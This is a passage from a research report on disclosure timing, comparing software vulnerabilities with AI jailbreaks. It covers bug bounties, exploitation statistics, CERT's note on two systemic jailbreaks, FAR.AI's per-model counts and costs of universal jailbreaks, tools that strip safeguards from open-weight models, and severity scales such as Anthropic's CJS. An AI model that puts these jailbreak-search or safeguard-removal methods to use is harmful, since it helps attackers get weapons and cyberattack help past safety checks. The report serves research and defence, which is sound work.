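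Maintainers who are still active may also be slow. Ayala, Tung and Garcia (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software*, studied 3,798 security advisories on GitHub and 4,033 reports from bug bounty platforms, which pay people for finding vulnerabilities. Among the bounty reports, 49% of those with a CVE identifier were resolved within two weeks, compared with 53% of those without one. Of the 49 maintainers who replied to a question about this, 46 said that vulnerabilities with a CVE took them longer. They most often cited the greater complexity and severity of these vulnerabilities, a more formal process, fear of public scrutiny, and a lack of resources.

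This doesn't refute the older result either. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues estimated the effect of publication on the chance of a patch, whereas Ayala and colleagues compared different vulnerabilities, and the harder ones are more likely to get an identifier. But the replies suggest that public attention can slow volunteers down as well as speed companies up. Bounties don't help much because they are small. In a sample of 1,000 bounty reports, the average reward was about $57 for finding a vulnerability with a CVE and about $5 for fixing it.

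### How attackers respond

Attackers can first learn of a vulnerability from an announcement or from the patch that fixes it. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) estimated how the number of attacks on a vulnerability changes after it is disclosed and after it is patched. When a vendor patched a vulnerability that had been secret, attacks spiked and then gradually declined. Patching a vulnerability that was already public reduced the number of attacks.

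How a vulnerability is published also affects its exploitation. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared vulnerabilities disclosed to everyone at once with those disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure led to earlier attacks that reached a larger share of the possible targets, but did not change the total volume of attacks. Earlier attacks are still worse for users because fewer users have installed a patch by then. The effect of full disclosure was stronger when many vulnerabilities became public at the same time, perhaps because attackers take advantage of overworked defenders.

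Neither study compared open software with closed. Sam Ransbotham of Boston College made that comparison in 2010, using two years of logs from intrusion detection systems, which monitor a network for signs of attack. According to LinuxInsider's *FOSS*, the logs contained 400 million alerts from 960 clients of the security company SecureWorks. Attempts to exploit open-source vulnerabilities began about three days sooner than attempts on closed-source ones and spread about 50% more widely among possible targets.

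In the abstract of a later version, *Does Open Source Code Increase Risk of Attacks based on Software Vulnerabilities?*, Ransbotham offers the explanation that attackers can use public source code to learn how to exploit a known vulnerability in a released program.

One practitioner immediately disputed the result on a security mailing list. In *Open Source Not Exploited More Often*, dave (2010) argued that such conclusions needed much more analysis and that better analysis would probably contradict them.

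One reason for caution about the three-day difference is how attacks were detected. Many intrusion detection systems recognize an attack by its signature, a pattern that someone must first write. Ransbotham found that attacks came sooner and spread further once a signature was available. If security companies write signatures sooner for open-source vulnerabilities, perhaps because they can read the code, some of the difference could reflect when the signatures appeared.

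Attackers don't need source code to exploit software. SecurityWeek lists the three vulnerabilities that intruders used most often to gain access in 2025 cases handled by Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. All three were in closed-source products, from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. Mandiant's clients may use more commercial software than most, so the list isn't evidence that closed software is attacked more often, but it does show that hiding the code gives limited protection.

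### Exploitation in 2025 and 2026

The studies of attacks are at least a decade old, and newer figures on exploitation appear to conflict with each other. Google's analysts put the mean time from a patch's release to the first exploitation at 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative figure means that, on average, attacks began before the patch came out. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes exploitation before a patch as routine.

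The security company VulnCheck reports a much longer time. Its median time from a vulnerability's publication to known exploitation was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025 (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

Both can be right because Google counts from the patch and VulnCheck from the CVE record, and because a mean can differ greatly from a median. A few vulnerabilities that attackers kept secret for months can make the mean negative. For example, if attackers exploit nine vulnerabilities 10 days after the patch and a tenth 180 days before it, the median is 10 days after the patch, but the mean is 9 days before it.

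Both figures also cover only vulnerabilities that are known to have been exploited, which are roughly 1% of the total in VulnCheck's data. As far as anyone knows, attackers never exploit the typical vulnerability, so the finding that exploitation comes a week before the patch does not apply to it.

Exploitation is not getting faster on every measure. VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on or before the day of publication for 23.43% of the exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, down from 28.93% in 2025. The number exploited within a month of publication stayed at about 200 while the number of published vulnerabilities rose quickly. But the security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed vulnerabilities with a CVSS score of 7 or more that attackers exploited in 2025, about twice as many as the year before.

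So publication can't have caused the first attack on nearly a quarter of exploited vulnerabilities, though it may have caused later ones. Help Net Security reports that in 2025, at least two groups of attackers were using a vulnerability in Microsoft's SharePoint before the patch, and three more started after it.

### What AI changes

AI tools now find many vulnerabilities, but so far attackers have exploited about the same share of these as of other vulnerabilities. VulnCheck identified 1,061 published vulnerabilities found with AI, and attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%). The share could still rise, because many of these vulnerabilities were recent and half of all known exploitation begins more than 80 days after publication.

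Poireault's article also describes Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organizations access to a model that is good at finding vulnerabilities so that they could secure their software. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings, but only 126 had led to published CVEs by July 2026, and attackers had exploited one. Some findings may be duplicates or mistakes, and others may be waiting for a patch. Even so, finding vulnerabilities no longer seems to be the slowest step. People still have to check each report, write the patch and publish the record.

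GitHub's advisory reviewers were behind before the AI tools arrived. In November 2023, they had 201,687 security advisories left to review, and GitHub doesn't alert affected projects until after the review. Ayala and colleagues calculated that clearing the backlog would take almost 94 years at the average rate of 5.89 reviews a day. Many of the advisories were old imports that GitHub may never intend to review, but reviewing only the 30,720 newer ones would still take about 14 years.

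Attackers can use the same tools, which makes it harder to keep a vulnerability secret before publication. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, relays a programmer's account of AI agents finding an unpublished vulnerability when told only roughly what it concerned. The programmer could have exploited it well before the public patch. Open-source projects often tell a limited group about a vulnerability under embargo while they prepare the patch, and a rumor from that group may now be enough for an attacker to find it.

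Two attacks from the second half of 2026 show how short the delays have become. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an investment firm's newsletter, describes an operator who used AI agents to attack a print-management program through two vulnerabilities disclosed four days earlier. The agents went from an empty workspace to the first break-in in less than four hours, and the campaign compromised 395 organizations. Seven weeks later, news of two critical vulnerabilities in PHP, the open-source language behind most websites, leaked before the patch was released. Amazon's decoy servers recorded attempts to exploit them 12 hours before the patch and four days before the official disclosure.

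The older statistics therefore remain partly accurate for software. Newer data also show that open-source developers fix most vulnerabilities before the official disclosure, and give some support to the finding that developers repair severe vulnerabilities faster. In projects where a public report came first, Liu and colleagues found a median of 13.5 days from the report to a proposed fix for critical vulnerabilities and 26 days for other vulnerabilities, but the two groups overlapped so much that the practical difference was negligible.

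When attackers had to study a fix by hand, leaving it in public code for 38 days before announcing it was a modest risk. If an AI agent can turn the fix into an attack in hours, defenders have less time to respond and the risk is larger. Mitra and Ransbotham also found that attackers prefer busy periods. If they still do, the large number of vulnerabilities in 2026 makes it more dangerous to publish one without a patch.

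It is less clear whether publication still has its two-and-a-half-fold effect on vendors. AI can help maintainers write patches, but it also means they receive many more reports, and a vendor with hundreds of public vulnerabilities can't treat each one as urgent.

### A maintainer and a willing user

Publication leads to repair by putting pressure on maintainers, who want to protect their project's reputation, and on users, who want to protect their machines. When a project has no maintainer, as with the abandoned GitHub projects, publication mostly informs attackers and users who can switch to another program.

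Even a good patch protects only the users who install it. Ayala and colleagues traced a critical vulnerability in dompdf, an open-source program that turns web pages into PDF files. Versions from 2.0 onward did not have it. But the organization responsible for the CVE record had left the record empty, so the vulnerability never reached NIST's database, and GitHub, which relies on that database, sent no alert. In late 2023, two years after the vulnerability received its identifier, 61 of the 100 most popular projects that used dompdf still supported only vulnerable versions.

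Users are often slow to patch even vulnerabilities that are known to be under attack. The credit-rating company Moody's found that these take a median of 87 days to be patched, according to *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026). That is about as long as VulnCheck's median of 80 days from publication to exploitation. We can't subtract one period from the other because they may not start on the same day, but many users evidently have not yet installed the patch when the attacks begin.

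## How soon after release do safeguard failures become public, and who reports them?

The CVE catalog records when software vulnerabilities became public, but jailbreaks almost never get such a record. Their dates come from social media posts, newspaper stories, developers' own reports and a few independent tests, all of which miss some jailbreaks. In the few cases with usable dates, somebody found or reported a failure within hours or days of release, whether the model was open-weight or closed. The effort needed to find a jailbreak varies much more than this delay, even among closed models.

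### Why jailbreaks rarely get a CVE identifier

OpenAI can assign CVE identifiers to vulnerabilities in its own products. It excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and asks people to report them through other channels (OpenAI, 2025). It also generally assigns identifiers only to faults in software that it distributes, so even an ordinary software fault in the servers behind ChatGPT would usually leave no CVE record. CVE counts are therefore a poor way to compare closed models with downloadable ones.

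In *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, the chipmaker NVIDIA makes a general case for leaving models out of the CVE catalog. Under the CVE program's policy, a vulnerability is a weakness that violates a product's guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA argues that a jailbroken model is applying its weights as trained, and that the fault lies in the application that failed to catch the request. It adds that an identifier is useful only if the problem is specific to one model and users can fix it, whereas jailbreaks affect models in general. It makes one exception, for models deliberately poisoned during training, because users can identify and avoid the tampered file.

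This reasoning works for a chatbot on a company's website, where the company can add a filter, but less well for a downloaded model, because the person running the application may be the attacker.

According to CVE Board minutes, a CVE working group drafted a playbook on when faults in AI systems should get CVE identifiers, and emphasized that most problems arise in applications rather than in the models.

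Some faults in those applications do have identifiers. GCVE's *CWE-1427* lists one in GitLab, a code-hosting platform, that could let an attacker obtain the contents of a private issue through prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into text that a model reads. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin on security policy, reports that Amazon and Cursor fixed a fault in their AI coding assistants in 2026 and published identifiers for it. Anthropic disputed that the same finding was a vulnerability in its own assistant. In both cases an outsider could harm the person using the product, which is not how a jailbreak causes harm. A search of the CVE catalog for the names of AI products will therefore return mostly faults in the software around the models, and very little about safeguards.

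### Where the reports go instead

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products and found that 36% had no public reporting channel and only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems. Policies accepted reports of model extraction, which means stealing a model by querying it, in nine of the ten cases where they mentioned it, but accepted reports of jailbreaks in three of 11. Google rejected jailbreak reports on the grounds that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. The first reason makes sense if the purpose is to protect Google's users from each other, but it doesn't account for other people whom a user might harm with the help of a dangerous answer.

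The reporting channels also change quickly, so counts from different years are hard to compare. At least 20 of the companies updated their AI-related terms in 2024, and Piao and colleagues counted 15 policies that included AI vulnerabilities for the first time. A rise in reports over that period could therefore come from new channels, even if safeguards stayed the same.

The best-known companies also differ in how they handle jailbreak reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, describe OpenAI and Anthropic as the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers, so both have a stake in the matter. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper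 emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programs for weapons-related jailbreaks. Participants have to apply, sign a confidentiality agreement and accept the company's judgment of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic's terms forbid them to disclose a jailbreak without its consent, even after it has fixed the problem. Software researchers understand coordinated disclosure as a private report followed by publication, and *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes both steps as widely accepted best practice. The bounties include only the first step. A jailbreak reported through one of them may never become public, so a company with a busy program could look safer than one with no program.

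Anthropic has a more open channel for reporting jailbreaks that get its closed model, Claude Fable 5, to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing anything, tell other affected developers, and publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The company set up the channel after the US government suspended access to the model over such a jailbreak. If people use it, Fable 5 may end up with more published cyber jailbreaks than a weaker model whose developer doesn't accept reports.

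Other finders publish immediately. In August 2025, OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models and offered $500,000 in a challenge to find new risks. Gülen (2025), in *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1*, reports that a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator instead posted screenshots of harmful answers on X within hours, probably hurting his chances of a prize. A post like this has an exact date, and no company can delay it. But screenshots don't show how many requests the jailbreak works on or whether the answers are accurate, and few people post about models they failed to break.

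The altered copies of open-weight models that people share are an additional public record of safeguard failures. The creator of one removal tool told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models without safeguards, and that users had downloaded these 13 million times, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The same article reports test results from the AI safety group Alice, which had not told Meta or Google before it shared its findings with the newspaper. People who find a failure have less reason to delay publishing it when the developer can't recall the model.

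Private testers are another source. Developers give organizations such as the UK AI Security Institute early access to a model and then publish some of the findings, often in the system card, a report that accompanies the release. The developer chooses when to publish, which may be weeks after the testers made the discovery.

### One note on eight products

The CERT Coordination Center has handled at least one jailbreak case as it would a software vulnerability. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covers chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, DeepSeek, Google, X, Mistral and Meta. One jailbreak affected all eight, and the other affected all but Meta's. Each used almost the same wording on every chatbot it affected.

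CERT notified five of the companies on March 6, 2025, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8, and published the note on April 25. The first five companies had 50 days to prepare, and X had 17. These intervals reflect CERT's procedure. Readers can't calculate from them how long the safeguards had held, because the note gives neither model versions nor release dates. All eight products share the April 25 publication date, although DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral publish model weights and Anthropic does not.

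Failures are also hard to count, because the note could count as one report, two jailbreaks or 15 combinations of a jailbreak and a product. It has a CERT number but lists no CVE identifier, so a study of the CVE catalog would leave it out. The list of affected products is uncertain too. CERT names DeepSeek among them, but DeepSeek's entry in the same note has the status "not affected" for the first jailbreak. DeepSeek described the finding as a traditional jailbreak, not a vulnerability in the system's architecture.

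The date of the first public failure should be more reliable than a count of failures, because only one person has to publish. But the first failure to become public may be fairly mild, because a careful finder will withhold a jailbreak that gives instructions for weapons.

### Proposals for a better record

Several researchers want a system for reporting AI flaws like the one for software vulnerabilities. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee say that harm from AI is reported largely ad hoc. They propose a structured process, modeled on coordinated disclosure, that would cover flaws that are not security vulnerabilities. Piao and colleagues cite other calls for standard report forms, legal protection for people who find flaws, and a relay that passes reports along the supply chain. Legal protection matters most for closed models, since testing them for harmful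 answers usually violates the developer's terms of use. A relay would help because many products can share one model and its weaknesses.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports all year, grade them by a shared standard and notify all affected developers at once. Finders could publish after a limited embargo. The clearinghouse would also publish the frequency, severity and repair time of jailbreaks for each model, roughly the information Schryen and others had for software. A first step is FLARE-AI, a tool that researchers from six American universities released in July 2026. It sends reports into CERT's coordination process, but developers can ignore them.

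Google objects that disclosure programs are the wrong way to handle jailbreaks, which take long-term work across several disciplines to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Even if they are right, an embargo is less useful for an open-weight model, because the developer can't fix the copies that other people hold.

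The engineering consortium MLCommons faced a related problem when it tested eight open-weight models. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) argue that publishing a benchmark differs from disclosing a vulnerability, because a benchmark publicly compares products while a vulnerability report describes a single defect. Readers need enough detail to trust the comparison, but if the testers publish the exact prompts, attackers can use them and developers can train their models to pass the test without making them more robust in general.

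Maple and colleagues treated every disclosure as irreversible and judged it by the worst harm that could realistically follow. They published an overall grade for each model, but averaged the results for particular hazards, such as weapons, across all eight models. The specific attacks remain secret, though authorized reviewers can examine them.

Because all eight models were open-weight, their developers could have declined publication only if a license or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did. An earlier version of the benchmark, MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, covered publicly available systems from leading vendors without naming them. The named results from the two versions are therefore all for open-weight models.

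### Four releases

Few cases have a good source for both the release and the first failure. The table lists four in which at least the interval between the two is clear.

| Model | Type | Release | First documented failure | Source of the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Open-weight | August 2025 | Jailbreak, posted within hours | An independent jailbreaker |
| Gemma 4 | Open-weight | 2026 | Safeguard removal, within 90 minutes | The author of a removal tool |
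| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | June 9, 2026 | Narrow cyber jailbreak, public within days | Amazon |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | July 9, 2026 | Universal cyber jailbreaks, found before release and public the same day | UK AI Security Institute |

Some entries are more reliable than others. Gülen gives August 7 as the release date of gpt-oss, which must be wrong because the jailbreak post is from August 6, but reports in both the headline and the text that the failure came on the first day. The figure for Gemma 4 comes from the tool's developer, who benefits from an impressive number. It also measures how long the removal took, so the altered copy may have become public later.

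It isn't obvious when the closed models were released. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners on June 26, after a government request to limit access, and to everybody on July 9. The system card published on July 9 reported that the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks, often within hours. The delay before disclosure was zero days from the public release, or 13 days from the preview. Open-weight models have a clearer release date, since anyone can keep a copy from the first day.

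Four cases could easily mislead, since a quick jailbreak is more newsworthy than a slow one. But Gülen also reports that Pliny had broken nearly every major OpenAI release within hours or days for about a year and a half, and those models were closed. Comparing them with gpt-oss is useful because the developer and the attacker stayed the same and only the openness changed. Pliny used the same basic approach on gpt-oss as on the earlier closed models, so he hardly needed access to the weights.

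The available dates therefore fit the first prediction, that openness doesn't change how soon failures become public, but these delays are too short to distinguish a strong safeguard from a weak one. For some of Schryen's software packages, by contrast, the first disclosure took more than a year.

The Gemma 4 case is an example of why removal should be timed separately, since the tool existed before the model did.

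### What a universal jailbreak costs to find

FAR.AI published the most detailed comparison of attack effort in July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested seven closed models, made up of the leading models from four companies and three of their predecessors or near relatives. The attacks had to get the models to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosives, or cyberattacks.

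The team started with 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. These can be combined in hundreds of millions of ways, so the researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random and had an experienced tester choose another 500. They ran each combination against a few harmful requests and kept only the promising ones for larger tests. In the last round, they tested each combination on 72 requests in one of five domains, with radiological and nuclear threats counted as one domain. A combination qualified as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests.

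The results for the four leading models differ enormously.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |

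The cost depends mainly on how many combinations an attacker has to try. Random combinations succeeded 63 times in 1,000 on Grok 4.5, so an attacker would need about 16 attempts per success, compared with about 56 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues use a more careful calculation that corrects for near-duplicate jailbreaks. The dollar figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for ranking models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. An attacker with the expert's experience would need far fewer attempts, since 77% of the expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.5 and 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

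A result of zero is harder to interpret. If 0.3% of all possible combinations worked against Claude Fable 5, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 1 in 20 chance of missing them all. With hundreds of millions of combinations, 0.3% is at least 300,000 jailbreaks. The expert's 500 failed attempts make such a large number less likely but can't rule it out, because one person chose them.

The grading may also have hidden some successful jailbreaks. Three automated graders had to agree that an answer was harmful, relevant and sufficiently detailed. Compared with human judgments of 600 answers, the graders wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the harmless ones but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured 75%. The misses were probably uneven, since many combinations passed for Grok and Gemini,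 but a jailbreak that worked on four out of five requests might still have failed the test.

The more important limitation is that Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the model's answers. These attacks work best against strong safeguards, but they cost too much to run at this scale. The models were also tested only in conversation, not as agents that carry out long tasks.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of July 13, but the UK AI Security Institute had found several before the model's release on July 9, including some that kept the model complying throughout long hacking tasks. Both results can be right, because a model can withstand 1,500 prepared attacks and still fail within hours against a skilled team that adapts. The institute also had privileged access and much more freedom in how it attacked, and OpenAI may have blocked some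 of the jailbreaks before FAR.AI's test.

Claude Fable 5 is a similar case. FAR.AI tested it after the government lifted the suspension, and counted only universal jailbreaks. The jailbreak that led to the suspension was reportedly narrow, so it would not have counted.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute measures jailbreaking effort in working time. Its expert testers took 10 minutes to find a jailbreak for one system and more than seven hours for another, about 40 times as long. Once found, both jailbreaks worked about equally well, so comparing only attack success rates would have missed the improvement. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop something like the harder attack.

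These measurements are already old. The institute's report came out on December 18, 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), and covers models released up to October of that year. The finding on GPT-5.6 Sol is newer, but "within hours" is too vague to show whether safeguards have improved since then. That finding also concerns cyberattacks, while the earlier times are for biology, which developers tend to defend more heavily. The institute found that the same model can be much quicker to break when the requests are not about biology.

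FAR.AI's results show similar differences within one company's products. When SpaceXAI replaced Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5, the number of the expert's combinations that were universal jailbreaks in biology fell from 10 to zero, but the number in each of the other four domains stayed about the same or rose.

In the institute's tests, the safeguards of open-weight models took about as long to break as those of the weaker closed models. Removing safeguards can also be quick, and it needs less skill. Financial Times journalists used a ready-made tool to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under 10 minutes, without special hardware. An expert took a similar time to break the safeguards of the first closed system in the institute's comparison.

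### Developers compared with openness

The fourth prediction was that the developer's policy matters more than openness. The leaderboard supports part of this prediction. An attacker could break two of the four leading models for a few hundred dollars at most, while FAR.AI's whole set of attacks failed on the other two. All the models were closed, so openness can't explain the difference.

Models from the same developer also had fairly similar results. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the other models from Anthropic and OpenAI, had no universal jailbreaks either, while both versions of Grok had many. This is better evidence that the developer matters than Schryen's figures on unpatched vulnerabilities, where Microsoft sold the products at both extremes. Differences in capability don't seem to explain the difference between developers. When the UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores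 on a difficult science test with their resistance to attack, the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

The leaderboard includes no open-weight models, so its results can't settle the other part of the prediction. MLCommons tested only open-weight models, but it used different attacks, requests and graders, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly. Settling the question would require testing open-weight and closed models with the same attacks, and also testing safeguard removal.

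The best closed developers' results may not carry over to open weights. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on layered defenses, such as the external filters that Anthropic introduced in May 2025. The developers run these layers on their own servers. The differences among closed developers are real, but they partly reflect how well each company has used defenses that it could no longer enforce if it published the weights.

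## Can a safeguard failure be scored as a software vulnerability is?

The effort it takes to find a jailbreak doesn't indicate how much harm it can do. Software researchers use CVSS scores to compare the severity of vulnerabilities, but CVSS rates damage to computer systems, and a jailbreak may not damage any. Anthropic has drafted a scale that rates a jailbreak largely by what it lets an attacker do that existing tools don't. This scale suits jailbreaks better, but its scores depend on which other tools are available, including open-weight models.

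### What a CVSS base score leaves out

In the current version of FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the base score covers only qualities of a vulnerability that stay the same over time and across users.

To calculate a base score, an analyst first records whether the attack works over a network, how complex it is, what privileges the attacker needs and whether another person has to act for it to succeed. The analyst then rates the damage to confidentiality (secrets leak), integrity (someone tampers with data) and availability (the service stops).

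Suppose someone jailbreaks a chatbot and gets working instructions for a weapon. The attack is simple, works over a network and needs no privileges. But it leaks no secrets from the company's servers, leaves the data there intact and doesn't interrupt the service. The formula gives the attack a score of 0.0 because it causes none of the three kinds of damage.

Another analyst might argue that the jailbreak violates the model's integrity by making it break its rules. Under CVSS version 3.1, this attack scores 7.5 if the damage is high for integrity and none for confidentiality and availability. By the same argument, a jailbreak that only makes the chatbot swear could also score 7.5. The score therefore depends on how the analyst interprets "integrity", and neither interpretation accounts for what the attacker learned.

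If the attacker asks for help exploiting a software vulnerability, that vulnerability's CVSS score isn't a good substitute either. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a study of requests that could help either attackers or defenders, instead rates how much work it would take to turn the model's answer into a real attack. Two requests for code that demonstrates the same severe vulnerability can get different scores on its four-level scale, because one answer might leave most of the work undone while the other is almost ready to use.

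### Fifty-six attacks with similar scores

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether standard scores can distinguish between attacks on language models. They collected 56 attacks, eight from each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and model extraction. They scored each attack with CVSS and three other software security systems: DREAD, the OWASP Risk Rating and Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a decision tree for choosing how urgently to respond.

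For the numerical systems, the measure of variation was the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For example, if the scores average 7 and have a standard deviation of 0.7, the coefficient is 10%. For CVSS and SSVC, whose factors have categories as values, the measure was entropy, which is zero if every attack falls into the same category and rises as the attacks spread across categories.

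The scores varied little between attacks. General factors distinguished the attacks better than factors that were specific to software or allowed only a fixed set of answers, as in CVSS.

The attacks were probably not really about equally serious, since they included both membership inference, which reveals whether a particular record was in the training data, and backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that someone plants in a model.

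But the method may have removed some variation. Three AI systems rated each factor, and the researchers averaged the ratings, rounded the result and checked the reasoning. Averaging and rounding both tend to make scores more alike. The researchers also tried the method on nine CVEs that already had official ratings. The AI ratings matched every CVSS factor for seven of the nine, but every SSVC factor for only one. Mansour Bahar and Wazan attribute the differences mainly to changes since the original assessments. The CVSS matches may be less impressive than they look, because those public scores could have been in the models' training data.

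Even perfect raters would have had trouble scoring a jailbreak technique, because its severity varies with the model. The same technique can produce a rude poem from a weak model or a new cyberattack from a strong one.

### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in mid-2026, after US export controls imposed over a jailbreak had led it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5. It is developing the scale with its Project Glasswing partners. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

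The level depends on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or much faster work for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets or types of attack it works on | One vulnerability | Many different tasks |
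| Ease of weaponization | How easily someone who knows the technique can turn it into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

Capability gain measures how much hacking expertise the model supplies, while ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models the attacker needs. If a jailbreak takes weeks of patient prompting but the model then finds vulnerabilities that experts had missed, the jailbreak would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If only one in 20 reported vulnerabilities is real and an expert has to pick it out, the attacker still needs much of the expertise that the model was supposed to supply.

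The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's examples, including a publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behavior for many kinds of attack, which gets CJS-4. A textbook example of SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query, gets CJS-0 because tutorials already explain it.

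Simple addition has two exceptions. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0, however easy or well known the jailbreak is. Otherwise, assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the model revealed a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, if the developer has no near-term fix, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous in combination with other known weaknesses.

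The floor prevents a company from lowering a high result after calculating it, but the company could still choose low scores for the individual axes.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Log4Shell was a vulnerability in Log4j, which many programs use to keep logs. It let attackers run their own code on other people's machines. According to Rapid7, it had a CVSS score of 10, the maximum, and the first fix came out on December 10, 2021.

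Anthropic gives three hypothetical examples in which a jailbroken model behaves the same way and finds Log4Shell. Two are set in December 2021, when by assumption no other tool can find the vulnerability. The jailbreak therefore gives attackers something new, and its capability gain is high. The third is set today, when every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

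Log4Shell still has a CVSS score of 10 because CVSS describes what an attacker can do to a machine that still has the vulnerability, and an unpatched machine is as exposed as ever. The CJS level, by contrast, describes what a jailbreak adds to the attacker's existing tools.

A CJS level can also rise. If a trusted finder keeps a jailbreak secret, its discoverability score is zero, but a leak would immediately raise that to the full score. A CJS level therefore needs a date, unlike a CVSS base score. Schryen could calculate median severity scores from vulnerabilities published years apart because base scores aren't supposed to change. Doing the same for jailbreaks would require either rescoring the older ones against today's tools or scoring each one against the tools available when it appeared. The two methods measure different things and could rank models differently.

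### Other ways to score jailbreaks

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, proposed its own jailbreak rating system in November 2026. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS and lists its criteria as capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's four axes. The Forum's members already use a related idea in their safety policies. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) explains that developers add safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold and could enable serious harm without them. A jailbreak scale based on capability gain would apply similar reasoning to failures of those safeguards.

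Mozilla's 0DIN program, which pays people for jailbreaks, uses a different approach. The *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives each jailbreak a score from 0 to 10:

Score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30S + 0.30Q)

V, M and S are the shares of tested vendors, models and subjects that the jailbreak affects, and Q is the average quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, and the answers average 80% quality. The score is 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.20 + 0.24) = 6.95.

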